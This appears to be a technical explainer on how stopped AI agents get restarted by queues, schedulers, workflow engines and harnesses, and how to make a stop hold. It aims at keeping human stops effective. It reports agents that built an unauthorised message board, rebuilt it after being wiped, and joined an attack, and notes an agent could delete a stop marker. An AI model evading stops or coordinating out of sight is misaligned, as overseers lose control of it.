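Celery's `revoke` command cancels a task by its identifier but leaves the task's message in the queue. Celery broadcasts the command to the workers, and each worker adds the identifier to a list in its own memory. A worker that later receives the task skips it if the identifier is on its list.

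Celery's *Workers Guide* warns that the list of revoked tasks vanishes if all the workers restart. A worker that starts while others are running copies their list, so the list is lost only when every worker is down at once. This happens when an operator stops the whole agent.

Suppose the invoice agent's queue runs on Celery, and the operator revokes 40 waiting invoices and then sets the agent to zero replicas. When the workers stop, their lists of revoked tasks are lost, but the 40 messages stay in the queue. When someone starts the replicas again, the new workers have empty lists and pay all 40 invoices. Revoking the invoices after setting the replicas to zero doesn't help, because Celery broadcasts the revocation to running workers and there are none. The task's recorded status may also mislead the operator. Since version 5.6, Celery has marked a task as `REVOKED` immediately, without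 waiting for a worker to discard it, so its message may still be in the queue.

Workers can keep the list between restarts if an administrator starts them with the `--statedb` option, which names a file to store it in. In Kubernetes, that file has to be on storage that outlasts the pod. The unofficial guide *persistent state management*, which quotes Celery's source code, shows that the worker saves the file from an exit handler, code that runs when a program exits normally. SIGKILL skips exit handlers, so a worker killed this way would lose the revocations it had received since it started. The list also has a size limit, 50,000 identifiers by default, above which revocations expire after three hours.

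Revoking a Celery task doesn't stop it if it is already running, unless the operator sets the `terminate` option. That option kills the worker process, which may have started another task by then, so Celery's documentation describes it as a last resort for administrators. A revocation also covers Celery's own retries, because they keep the task's identifier, but not a new task that another program submits for the same work, such as processing an invoice.

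To stop a waiting task permanently, the operator has to remove its message from the queue. The command `celery purge` deletes all the messages waiting in a queue, including those for valid invoices. It does not delete messages that workers have reserved but not yet acknowledged, and these return to the queue when the workers disconnect. The operator should therefore stop the workers before purging. With Redis, this works only if the workers shut down cleanly, because a killed worker's messages return to the queue only after the visibility timeout.

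### Schedules that catch up on missed runs

A schedule creates new work, so it can start an agent even after an operator has dealt with every existing task. Pausing the schedule prevents this, but when someone resumes it, some schedulers start a run that fell due during the pause.

A Kubernetes CronJob creates a Job at set times, and an operator can pause it by setting its `suspend` field to true. The Kubernetes documentation page *CronJob* describes runs that fall due during the suspension as missed. If the CronJob has no deadline for late starts, which is the default, Kubernetes starts the missed Jobs as soon as someone lifts the suspension.

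Suppose an operator suspends the invoice agent's 02:00 run on a Tuesday morning. The following Monday at 09:00, a colleague who believes the fault is fixed turns the schedule back on, expecting the first run that night. Kubernetes starts one immediately, before anyone has arranged to watch it. The documentation refers to missed Jobs in the plural, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate startingDeadlineSeconds setting for kubernetes CronJobs* records a 2025 test in which engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found that only one Job starts. One run is enough to do the damage, because it covers every invoice that has fallen due, including those from the six missed nights.

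The field `startingDeadlineSeconds` limits how late a run may start. With a deadline of one hour, turning the schedule back on at 09:00 starts nothing until the next run at 02:00. Turning it back on at 02:30 still starts the run due at 02:00. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the controller also doesn't start a late run if more than 100 have been missed, but a nightly schedule would take more than three months to reach that limit.

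Suspending a CronJob doesn't affect a Job it has already started, so to stop a run partway through, the operator also has to suspend that Job. Pods that end because of a suspension don't count as failures, so they don't use up the Job's retries (Kubernetes, 2021). Pods that had already finished still count towards completion when the Job resumes. By default, deleting a CronJob also deletes the Jobs it created. A synchronisation tool can undo the CronJob's suspension or deletion if the configuration repository still contains the old version.

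systemd timers can catch up in a similar way. With the setting `Persistent=true`, systemd stores the time of a timer's last run on disk. When the timer starts again, after a reboot or after an operator stopped it, systemd starts the service immediately if at least one run fell due in the meantime. However many runs the timer missed, systemd starts only one. An operator who doesn't want it can run `systemctl clean --what=state` on the stopped timer, which deletes the stored time.

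Other schedulers separate resuming a task from catching up on the runs it missed. StreamSets, a system for moving data, lets the user decide whether a resumed task ignores all its missed runs or performs one of them (*Missed Execution Handling*). Temporal, a workflow engine, treats outages and pauses differently. If the Temporal service itself was down, a schedule's catch-up window, one year by default, sets how late a missed run may start. Runs that fall due while someone has paused the schedule start later only if a person requests them with the backfill command. A long catch-up window is still dangerous if the operator tries to stop an agent by shutting down the Temporal service, because the missed runs can start when the service returns.

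### Batch clusters that requeue jobs

Universities and research laboratories often run long computations on shared clusters, where a scheduler such as Slurm assigns jobs to machines. An agent that works for hours may run there as a batch job. If its machine fails, Slurm by default puts the job back in the queue under the same job number and runs its script again from the beginning on another machine. If the script looks for a checkpoint and finds one, the agent continues its earlier work from there.

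When an operator ends a job with `scancel`, Slurm marks it as cancelled and doesn't requeue it. If the operator switches off the machine instead, Slurm loses contact with it, declares it down after five minutes by default, and requeues the job. If the company ran its nightly payments this way, an operator could stop that night's run with `scancel`, but cutting the power would only move it to another machine.

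Clusters limit how long a single job may run, so people often submit a long computation as a chain of jobs, each of which waits for the one before it. If the next job waits with Slurm's `afterany` condition, it starts once its predecessor has ended for any reason, including cancellation, so the operator has to cancel the whole chain. An administrator can also bring back a cancelled job with `scontrol requeue` while Slurm still has its record, normally for a few minutes.

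### Durable execution: the journal and replay

The workflow engine's servers keep a journal of the completed steps that let another replica continue a payment. Developers call this durable execution. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes how it works in Restate, a workflow engine whose maker published the article. The journal stores each model reply, tool call result and timer. After a failure, the engine sends the task to another worker, which runs the code again from the start. The engine supplies the stored result for each completed step instead of repeating the step, and the code runs normally from the first step without a result.

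Suppose a payment in the invoice example has four steps: read the invoice, compare it with the order, instruct the bank, and mark the invoice as paid. An operator kills the replica after the second step. The workflow engine gives the payment to another replica, which reuses the stored results of the first two steps and then instructs the bank. The journal also contains the model's replies, so the new replica doesn't query the model again about whether to pay. If the model misclassified a fraudulent invoice as real, the new replica acts on the same error.

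Killing more workers doesn't change the journal. Temporal, for example, keeps retrying a failed step unless the developer has set a limit. If no workers are running, the payment stays open and resumes when a worker returns, perhaps weeks later.

The timing of the kill matters for the step in progress. If the replica dies after the bank has accepted the payment but before the journal has stored the result, the engine has no record that the step succeeded and runs it again. Jarmak describes a common defence, in which the worker stores its intention to pay, with an identifier, before it contacts the bank. A replacement worker finds the intention and repeats the request with the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. This protects against paying twice, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the invoice to stay unpaid, because the stored intention leads the next worker to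 try again.

### Cancel, terminate and reset in Temporal

Temporal's cancel command requests that a workflow end, and a separate command ends it outright. Temporal records the cancel request in the workflow's history, and a worker running the workflow's code then receives it. The code can clean up and finish, or ignore the request and continue. This is useful for ordinary business processes, since a half-completed order may need a refund before it ends. But when an agent has gone wrong, its own program determines what happens next. Cancelling also needs a running worker. If the operator sets the invoice agent to zero replicas and then cancels its payment workflows, they stay open, and the cancellation code runs only when the replicas return.

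The terminate command makes Temporal's server close the run and record a final status without involving the workflow's code, even if every worker is down. After that, no worker can continue the run by replaying it. However, termination doesn't stop a step that is already in progress. A replica in the middle of a request to the bank can still finish it, even though Temporal will discard the result, so the operator has to stop the replicas as well.

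An agent may also have divided its work among child workflows. By default, Temporal terminates the children when their parent closes, but a developer can choose to let them continue. Terminating only a child may not stop the work, because the parent receives an error and its code may start a replacement.

The final status applies to one run of the workflow. An engineer can use Temporal's reset command to start a new run from an earlier point in the workflow's history, even after termination, as long as Temporal still has that history. The new run keeps the results from before that point and repeats everything after it. If the engineer resets a payment to a point before the bank received the instruction, the agent pays again unless the bank recognises the duplicate. Engineers normally use reset to repair work that a bug has damaged, and they can reset many workflows at once with a query. If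 the query is too broad, it can include payments that an operator terminated on purpose.

A program may also start a new workflow under the old identifier, which Temporal permits by default once the earlier workflow has closed. A developer can configure Temporal to block this, but only while it keeps the record of the earlier run. Terminating an invoice's workflow permanently ends that run, but the payment stays stopped only if no one resets the workflow and no program starts it again.

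### Restate, and agents with checkpoints only

Restate offers similar commands for agents. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) explains that every request to an agent receives an identifier that remains valid through crashes and software updates. Cancelling the request raises an exception in the agent's code, which can catch it and undo completed steps before the request enters a final failed state. Pausing keeps the request open so that a later resume command can continue it from where it stopped. This suits interruptions such as database maintenance, but it means a single command can restart the task.

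Like a reset in Temporal, Restate's restart command can rerun a request that has reached a "final" state, whether it succeeded or failed. The user can choose which step to restart from. The company gives the example of an insurance claim that three people had approved before a bug in the currency conversion stopped it. Restarting just before the conversion means the reviewers don't have to approve the claim again.

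Preserving old approvals is risky if someone stopped the agent on purpose. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an invoice whose supplier is put on a blocklist after the payment is approved. Their experimental system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. It marks the approval as used before the first irreversible action, so if the process then crashes, a retry can't rely on that approval. EffectMatch also saves rejections. In the invoice example, two newly started workers read the saved rejection and didn't go on to the dependent task. Durable storage that lets a payment survive a crash can therefore also keep a refusal in force, provided the workers have to read the refusal before they act.

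Restarting can also bring back faulty code. Van Dongen recommends that a task finish on the software version it started on, so that an update doesn't disrupt it partway through. Deploying a corrected invoice agent then affects only new payments, and a paused payment that someone resumes still runs the version that made the operator intervene. Restate lets users move a restarted task to a newer version, but they have to choose this.

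Some agent frameworks save checkpoints without supervising the work. LangGraph, a library for building agents, saves progress after each node, a unit of the program that may contain several tool calls. The library runs inside the agent's process, so if that process dies, the work continues only when another program calls LangGraph with the identifier of the saved conversation. Van Dongen, whose employer sells the alternative, counts this as a weakness, but it makes an agent easier to stop. The operator has to find the program that would make that call, often a queue or a web server, and there may not be one. If the work does resume, the agent is more likely to repeat an action than it would be with a journal, because a node that failed partway restarts from the beginning.

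### One invoice in several records

The invented company has a queue, a workflow engine and a schedule, so a single invoice may have a record in each. Suppose the operator only terminates the invoice's workflow. The replica handling the invoice never reports it as finished, so 15 minutes later the queue delivers it to another replica, which starts a new workflow. If the operator also deletes the queue message, the invoice is still unpaid in the company's accounts, and the run scheduled for 02:00 will find it when looking up unpaid invoices that are due.

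The nightly run would skip the invoice if the operator marked it as on hold in the accounts, assuming the run checks for that mark. Placing the hold first would also help, because a replica that receives the invoice from the queue could check the accounts before starting a workflow. The operator would still have to terminate the existing workflow, which started before the hold existed.

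## Stopping an agent session that its harness resumes

Unlike queues and orchestrators, a harness can distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash, because the user's cancel command passes through it. It can record that a person ended the run and not resume it after the next restart. OpenClaw does this, but only when the person cancels the run through the harness, not when they kill the program. In several agent frameworks, an action can still take effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled.

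### How OpenClaw finds interrupted sessions

According to OpenClaw's published recovery rules, its Gateway tracks unfinished work in three ways. When the Gateway accepts an ordinary text message in an existing main session, it saves the message and marks the session as running before it calls the model. When someone requests a restart, the Gateway stops accepting new work and gives active runs five minutes by default to finish. It then puts a recovery marker on every session that is still busy and aborts those runs. Each time the Gateway starts, it scans its records for sessions still marked "running" that have no owner in the new process.

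The scan catches crashes and kills alike, because the old Gateway had no time to write anything in either case.

The Gateway resumes the interrupted sessions a few seconds after startup. If the agent had already written its final answer, the Gateway gives it the text to deliver so that it doesn't have to redo the work. If it isn't clear whether an earlier action took effect, the Gateway normally limits the resumed agent to tools that are safe to use after a restart. But a session with Full Access, the widest permission level, usually keeps its ordinary tools so that the agent can find out what happened and finish the task.

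Recovery has also become less cautious. In July 2026, OpenClaw did not resume a session that had ended on a stale request for approval. Instead, the agent posted a short notice asking the user to send the request again. By September, OpenClaw continued such sessions from the saved conversation. The old approval request remains invalid, but the agent now resumes without any action from the user.

### Cancelling, restarting and killing

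OpenClaw treats a user's explicit cancellation as final and doesn't replay the cancelled message. A run that exceeds its time limit also ends permanently. When a restart aborts a run, OpenClaw records the restart as the reason, and the run stays recoverable.

| What the person does | What happens to a run in progress |
|---|---|
| Cancels the run | It ends for good |
| Requests a restart | It gets up to five minutes to finish, and otherwise resumes after the restart |
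| Kills the Gateway | It resumes after the Gateway next starts |
| Suspends the Gateway with its own suspend command | Recovery waits until someone resumes the Gateway |
| Puts the computer to sleep | It can continue when the computer wakes |

OpenClaw doesn't say so explicitly, but it is fairly safe to infer from the rules that killing the Gateway is a weaker way to stop a run than cancelling it. A kill leaves the session marked as running and leaves no chance to record a cancellation, so the next Gateway resumes the session.

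An orderly stop doesn't cancel the run either, so it is safer to cancel the run before stopping the Gateway. If the Gateway has hung and can't process a cancellation, the operator has to kill it and keep its supervisor from restarting it. An operator who lets the Gateway restart in order to cancel the run may have only a few seconds before the agent resumes.

Writing "stop" in the chat may not cancel anything either. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists ways a harness can handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. It can hold the message until the current run ends, so the agent reads it only after finishing. It can pass the message to the model at the next step, which is quicker but still depends on the model following it. Joshi describes the reliable option as a separate stop request, which goes ahead of all waiting messages and identifies its sender.

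Before a restart, OpenClaw waits for active runs to finish and rejects new messages in the meantime. If a user requests a restart because the agent is misbehaving and then writes "stop", they could get an error while the agent keeps running for up to five minutes.

### Limits on repeated recovery

OpenClaw gives each interrupted main session three automatic recovery attempts. The Gateway stores the count so that another restart doesn't reset it. OpenClaw deducts an attempt before it sends the agent a request to resume, and restores it only if the Gateway explicitly rejects the request. When the attempts run out, the Gateway marks the session with a lasting "tombstone" that prevents further automatic recovery. Someone then has to inspect the session and start a replacement with `/new` or `/reset`. OpenClaw's repair tool doesn't undo the tombstone.

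An operator could, in principle, end a session by killing the Gateway until OpenClaw runs out of recovery attempts. This would work only if OpenClaw counts every kill as part of the same interruption. Even then, the agent could act between kills. Cancelling the run once has the same result and takes less time.

Repeated kills also trigger OpenClaw's crash-loop breaker. After three unclean starts within five minutes, the next Gateway starts without its channels, the connections to the chat services people use to reach the agent. The Gateway is still running, but an operator who watches only the chat may think the agent has stopped because it has gone silent. OpenClaw describes the breaker as holding back channels and other side services, so it may not keep sessions from resuming. After five minutes without another unclean start, the same Gateway connects the channels.

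The breaker does preserve one kind of deliberate stop. If an operator has manually stopped a channel, the Gateway leaves it down when it reconnects the others. OpenClaw has to record why each channel is down, because a channel that an operator stopped and one that the breaker held back are both inactive.

### Subagents and other programs that resume work

An agent can delegate parts of a task to subagents, each with its own session. OpenClaw stores the list of subagents in a database, restores it at startup, and resumes any interrupted subagents with their original task. If the main agent was waiting for its subagents, the Gateway resumes them first and reports back to the main agent once they have all finished.

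The Gateway doesn't resume a subagent that was interrupted more than two hours ago. OpenClaw explained in July that the limit keeps a Gateway that was down overnight from reviving stale work. A task that had been running all day still resumes if the interruption is recent. If an operator kills the Gateway at 14:00 and a colleague restarts it at 15:30, the subagents continue. The limit applies only to subagents, so an operator shouldn't rely on a long outage to end the main agent's work.

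The Gateway's recovery doesn't cover some sessions because another program is responsible for them. Scheduled sessions run again at their next set time. If a code editor manages a session through a connection to OpenClaw, the editor decides whether to resume it. An open browser tab can also restart work, because OpenClaw's web interface keeps a copy of each message until the Gateway confirms that it has reached the session's transcript. If the Gateway dies before then, the tab reconnects and submits the message again unless the user has cancelled.

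### A crash marker that survives a stop

A harness that recovers from crashes usually marks work as unfinished when it begins and removes the mark when it ends. A cancellation has to remove the mark too. Joshi warns that if the mark survives a deliberate stop, a restart continues the work that the person stopped. He labels this case "Believed", meaning he hasn't confirmed it with a dedicated test. No count exists of how often it happens, but the fault is easy to introduce because tests may never run the stop and recovery code together.

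Joshi's paper lists 30 design decisions, each with rules a harness should satisfy. It draws mainly on Crewroom, a private desktop harness he built, and on informal tests of ten others. Nobody outside the project has reviewed Crewroom or repeated the tests. In the table below, "Tested" means that Crewroom had a passing test for the rule, and "Open" means that Joshi found the rule broken or unresolved there.

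| Rule | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| The harness logs an action with side effects before the tool starts, and its result before showing it | Tested |
| After a kill, every tool call has one result, or the chat waits for a person to settle what happened | Tested |
| A call that never started has the result "not run" | Open: after a crash it reads "outcome unknown" |
| A restart never continues a run that someone stopped | Believed |
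| After a stop, no new tool starts and no request goes to the model | Tested |
| A stop withdraws all open approval requests | Tested |
| A stop also ends the helper agents, with a record of who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives only true information about the stop | Open |
| The program exits with the right code after its closing routines | Open |

The second rule allows more cautious recovery than OpenClaw's. Joshi saw harnesses that accept no new messages after a crash until a person acknowledges the lost run. Such a harness can also treat a deliberate stop as a crash, but this does less harm because the work stays stopped until someone looks at it.

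Joshi also lists ways a harness can mishandle a stop. If a user presses Stop while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, the harness may treat the stop as another failure. If an approval request stays on the screen after the stop, a late click on "Allow" may run the action. These cases may not be rare. Over about three weeks of one person's use, Crewroom logged 40 runs stopped by the user and 38 retried requests, although the two counts cover somewhat different periods.

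### Commands that outlive a cancellation

Joshi tested the Crewroom harness by starting a 30-second command and pressing Ctrl-C after four seconds. Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". But in all three runs the command finished its work, and Crewroom waited for it and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which normally means success. Crewroom sent no further requests to the model, so the stop had ended the agent's run but not the command in progress.

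In a separate test, Joshi killed Crewroom at the same point. In all three runs, the command also stopped, but the session could still be resumed. Ctrl-C, by contrast, had ended the session but left the command running. Three runs on one harness can't show how common this is, but anyone can repeat the test on their own harness in a minute.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, looked for similar faults in six open-source frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses. He wrote very small workflows with no language model, in which a tool adds a line to a log at the moment its action takes effect. Before each test he fixed what would count as a violation:

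- After a cancellation, the caller learns that the run has ended, but the tool's action takes effect later.
- After a timeout, the caller learns that time has run out, but the action takes effect later.
- During a pause for approval, another action in the same step takes effect before the person decides.
- After a resume, an action from before the pause happens a second time.

| Framework | Acts after cancellation | Acts after timeout | Acts during approval pause | Repeats after resume |
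|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | Yes, before the caller learns of the timeout | Has no approval before actions | No result |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a cancelled action still takes effect depends on how the tool runs. In the five Python frameworks, the failures involved tools running in a separate thread, as ordinary blocking code often does. The framework can stop waiting for the thread but doesn't stop the thread. The same action written as a coroutine, code that Python can interrupt whenever it pauses to wait, stopped correctly in the three frameworks where Khan tested it. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even this kind of code kept running after the cancellation.

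Suppose the invoice agent sends its payments from such a thread. An operator cancels the run and the framework confirms the cancellation, but two seconds later the thread sends the bank a payment instruction and the supplier is paid. A search for restart sources would not find the cause, because nothing restarted.

The timeout results also show that these failures are avoidable. OpenAI's SDK rejects its timeout on a tool it can't interrupt. CrewAI accepts a timeout on such a tool but reports it only after the tool has finished and its action has taken effect. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. With both, the action took effect after the deadline.

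### Approval requests that pause only part of a run

An operator may use approval requests to pause an agent while a person checks its work. Khan found that, in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, the request paused only one branch of the work. An action in a parallel branch still ran, and rejecting the request came too late to prevent it.

Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the workflow did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step. A developer can therefore make an action wait by placing it after the approval, but can't assume that the approval delays every other action.

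Real models can cause this problem by putting a call that needs approval in the same reply as other calls. Khan gave four models three tasks that he knew would provoke such replies and connected them to LangGraph, with the approval on one branch and the action on another. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with DeepSeek's model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every such reply led to an early action, but the workflow's design made that nearly certain, so the informative result is how often the models produced these replies.

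That share seems to be low in less contrived tasks. Khan examined 71 replies containing calls that would need approval on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks written by other researchers, and none also contained a harmless lookup. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 such replies did combine two or more consequential actions, though. Khan calls the gap latent, meaning the frameworks permit the failure but current models seldom trigger it on ordinary tasks.

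Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports of related failures. Two concern cancellation, including a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Six concern repeated work after a resume. The other five concern several approval requests at once. None of those five describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from his own tests, though users might have encountered it without noticing.

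### Repeated actions, and what a journal fixes

LangGraph restarts an interrupted node from the beginning, so any action the node took before requesting approval happens twice, in both the Python and JavaScript versions. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK keep the completed work instead of repeating it. LangGraph's documentation mentions the repetition, but a developer who hasn't read that part could build an agent that pays an invoice, asks for approval of the next step, and pays the invoice again when the approval arrives.

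A workflow engine with a journal solves this problem but not the others. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, with automatic retries turned off. When he forced a new worker to replay the whole history, the completed action was not repeated. But a parallel action went ahead while the workflow was waiting for an approval, and an action that had exceeded its deadline still took effect, neither of which Temporal guarantees to prevent.

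Temporal's server delivers a cancellation to a running step in its reply to a heartbeat, a signal the step sends to show that it is still working. A step that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical step without them completed its action after the caller had received the cancellation. Developers who want an agent's long steps to stop when cancelled therefore have to program the heartbeats.

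### A separate check before each action

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small program outside the framework that checks each action before a tool carries it out. The tool sends SoundGate the run's identifier and a name for the action, and proceeds only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate holds actions that need approval and refuses those that a person has rejected or that repeat an action it has already released. After someone cancels a run, it refuses every later action from that run, including any from a thread that survived the cancellation.

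The gate therefore doesn't have to stop the thread. In the invoice example, the thread would continue after the cancellation and request SoundGate's permission to instruct the bank, and SoundGate would refuse. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs with real models produced an early action. If SoundGate crashes and restarts, it can restore the list of cancelled runs from disk. If a tool can't reach SoundGate, the tool should do nothing.

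In Khan's tests, connecting a Python framework to the gate took a 22-line wrapper, and the gate added about a millisecond to each action. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted. During development, randomised tests and formal checks found two bugs in the gate, one of which could have released the same action twice, and Khan fixed both.

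SoundGate protects only the actions that pass through it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass SoundGate. Khan recommends restricting the agent's network access at the operating-system level so that its tools can reach only SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to the bank.

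SoundGate attaches each cancellation to one run and deliberately treats the same action in another run as new. If the harness, or a queue behind it, automatically restarts the stopped work under a new run identifier, the gate would release every action that doesn't need approval. The cancellation holds only if the resumed work keeps its old identifier or someone cancels the new run too.

### Cancelling one agent in a group

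Cancelling an agent's run may leave its results with other agents, which can then continue the work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents used a shared software repository as an unauthorised message board during security evaluations. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 agents later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

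Existing tools tend to stop either too little or too much. Zhan and colleagues note that A2A, a protocol through which agents from different developers can give each other tasks, cancels tasks one at a time. Cancelling a task doesn't stop agents that have already read its output. LangGraph can interrupt a whole workflow, or return it to a checkpoint and run it again from there, but returning to a checkpoint restarts the workflow.

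The researchers measured the difference in a smart-home service where a planning agent had produced a faulty schedule. A second agent read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. An alert identified the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the second agent started work. The table gives the average number of commands per run after the alert.

| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands | Commands from an unaffected agent |
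|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the planning agent's connections to others | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team of agents | 0 | 10 |
| Block all commands to devices | 0 | 0 |
| AIRLOCK | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing at this stage, because the second agent had already stored the error in its memory. When the alert came before that agent had read the schedule, blocking it prevented every wrong command.

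AIRLOCK, the researchers' own system, records which agent has read what. After an alert, it uses those records to find the affected agents and either pauses them or withdraws their permission to act. In the smart-home test, it could block the second agent's access to the lamp while letting the agent keep answering questions, but nearly all of those answers still relied on the faulty schedule. Across a wider set of tests, the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it.

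AIRLOCK needs an alert that correctly identifies the source of the fault. Like SoundGate, it can block only actions that pass through it. Its records also help someone who stops agents by hand, because they show which other sessions have read the stopped agent's output and may need cancelling too. For example, if the invoice agent had already passed a fraudulent bank account number to a second agent that prepares the next day's payments, cancelling only the invoice agent's run would leave the number in the second agent's session.

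## Recording a stop so that it is not mistaken for a crash

A restart source that finds an agent dead can mistakenly restart an agent that someone stopped on purpose, or leave down one that only crashed. It can rarely tell from the death itself which happened, and if it has to guess, restarting is usually the better choice. To make a stop last, the operator therefore has to record it where restart sources will read it.

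### The cost of guessing

Let p be the probability that a death was deliberate, R the cost of an unwanted restart and D the cost of needless downtime. Restarting costs pR on average, and leaving the agent down costs (1 − p)D. Restarting is cheaper when pR < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p < D / (R + D)

Suppose the invoice agent's processes die 1,000 times a year and an operator deliberately causes two of those deaths, so p = 0.002. Without an automatic restart, an engineer takes 100 minutes on average to bring the agent back after a crash, and each minute costs $1, so D = 100. An unwanted restart costs $10,000 in wrong payments, so R = 10,000. The threshold is 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, and p is well below it.

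The rule therefore restarts the agent every time. Over the year, the two unwanted restarts cost $20,000, compared with $99,800 for leaving the agent down after 998 crashes. The rule makes the cheaper choice on average, but it undoes both deliberate stops. If R exceeded $49,900, the rule would instead leave the agent down every time, including after every crash.

A supervisor could revise p based on how the process died. Suppose both deliberate stops used SIGKILL, and one crash in ten also ends that way. About 102 deaths a year then involve SIGKILL, two of them deliberate, so p for these deaths is nearly 0.02. That is above the threshold, so the rule leaves the agent down after all 102 deaths, including the 100 crashes. This does less harm overall than always restarting, but engineers have to restart the agent by hand about twice a week.

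The evidence is often weaker than in this example. *KEP-3329* (2022), a Kubernetes design proposal about retrying failed Jobs, compares the traces left by pods that were ended in more than a dozen ways. Four causes left the same exit code, 137, and the same reason, "Error": the scheduler removing the pod to make room for a more important one, an administrator emptying the machine for maintenance, the disk filling up, and someone stopping the container directly. When a program handled SIGTERM during an orderly machine shutdown, it exited with code 0, and Kubernetes recorded its pod as having succeeded. When a machine lost its connection, the pod's recorded phase stayed at "Running", with no exit code. *KEP-3329* concludes that no field reliably separated the failures worth retrying from the rest.

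In Kubernetes, the component that ends a pod records the reason by adding an entry called `DisruptionTarget` to the pod's status, with a reason such as `PreemptionByKubeScheduler`. Any pod can receive this entry, even one that doesn't belong to a Job, according to the announcement of the stable version (Kubernetes, 2024).

The `DisruptionTarget` entry marks pod failures that the cluster caused and that a retry can fix, so it is close to the opposite of a stop record. A developer can still use it to reverse a Job's usual default, so that a pod is replaced only if its failure has a known harmless cause. The Job's failure policy would replace pods that have the entry, and end the whole Job after any exit code outside a short list reserved for temporary faults. If an operator kills the container directly, it exits with code 137 and the pod doesn't get the entry, so the Job stays down. But a Job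 that exceeds its own memory limit also stays down, and if an operator empties the machine to get rid of the agent, the pod gets the entry and is replaced elsewhere. The policy doesn't apply to Deployments, so the invoice company couldn't use it for its three replicas.

### Where to put the record

A stop record is a stored statement that someone deliberately stopped an agent or a piece of its work. An operator or developer can put it in several places, which differ in who can read it and how easily it can disappear.

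| Place | Who can read it | What it survives | Who can forge or erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code or signal | The supervisor directly above the process | Little beyond that supervisor's next decision | The program itself, or anyone who can signal it |
| Marker file | Programs on the same machine | Process deaths and reboots, but not the loss of the disk | Anything that can write to the directory, possibly including the agent |
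| Desired-state field | The orchestrator's controllers | Reboots and controller restarts | People with edit rights, autoscalers and synchronisation tools |
| Final task status | The workflow engine and its workers | The death of every worker, until the engine deletes the task's history | Anyone who can reset the task or submit the work again |
| Central stop service | Every program that a developer has connected to it | The loss of any machine outside the service | The service's administrators, and anyone with their credentials |

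A marker file is easy to add, but an agent that can run shell commands could delete it while clearing up a directory, without intending to evade a stop. The file should therefore belong to an account that the agent can't use. A central service needs the same separation. One of the harness faults that Joshi lists is a settings interface that accepts an agent's own credential. His test is to call the interface once with a person's credential and once with the agent's, and check that only the person's call succeeds.

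A desired-state field is harder to lose, but it records only a number. A colleague who finds the invoice agent at zero replicas can't tell whether an operator stopped it because of fraud or someone turned it off to save money over a holiday. The operator can attach a note to the Deployment to explain the stop to other people, but the note doesn't affect what Kubernetes runs.

A final task status works only if deliberate stops have their own status. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose three final states. "Completed" means the work met its success criteria, "terminated" means a policy or a person with authority stopped it, and "failed" means the system couldn't finish and found no permitted way to recover. Their paper is an architecture proposal without test results, but the distinction is easy to adopt, and a retry program can use it to retry failed work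 and leave terminated work alone. Joshi similarly requires a harness to record exactly one reason for the end of each run. He warns that a harness that handles an error locally may record the run as "completed", so the history looks healthy.

A central stop service is the only one of these places that all four restart sources in the invoice example could share. It can be very small, such as one table in a database that the company already backs up and monitors. An off-the-shelf orchestrator or queue won't check it, but the company can put the check in the harness instead, so that a new process reads the stop record before it does anything else and again before it takes each invoice. The orchestrator may then start a replica after a stop, but the replica does no work. It should stay running but idle, because if it exits, the orchestrator will keep restarting it and someone may try to repair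 the apparent crash.

The company can also record the stop in the other places. An operator who writes the central record and sets the Deployment to zero replicas creates two obstacles to a restart. If the records disagree, the harness should stay down as long as any of them shows a stop.

### What the record has to contain

The harness needs some of the record's fields to decide whether to start the agent, and the rest are for the person who comes across the stopped agent a week later.

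| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All supplier payments by the invoice agent, under any run or task identifier | Shows which work must not start |
| Issuer | The duty operator's own account | Shows who had the authority and whom to ask |
| Time | Wednesday, 10:05 | Lets people match the stop with logs and payments |
| Reason | Payments to a supplier whose bank details changed without confirmation | Shows what needs fixing |
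| Epoch | 8 | Puts the stop in order relative to earlier and later decisions |
| Condition for lifting | The supplier confirms its details and the finance lead approves | Keeps a crash repair from ending the stop |

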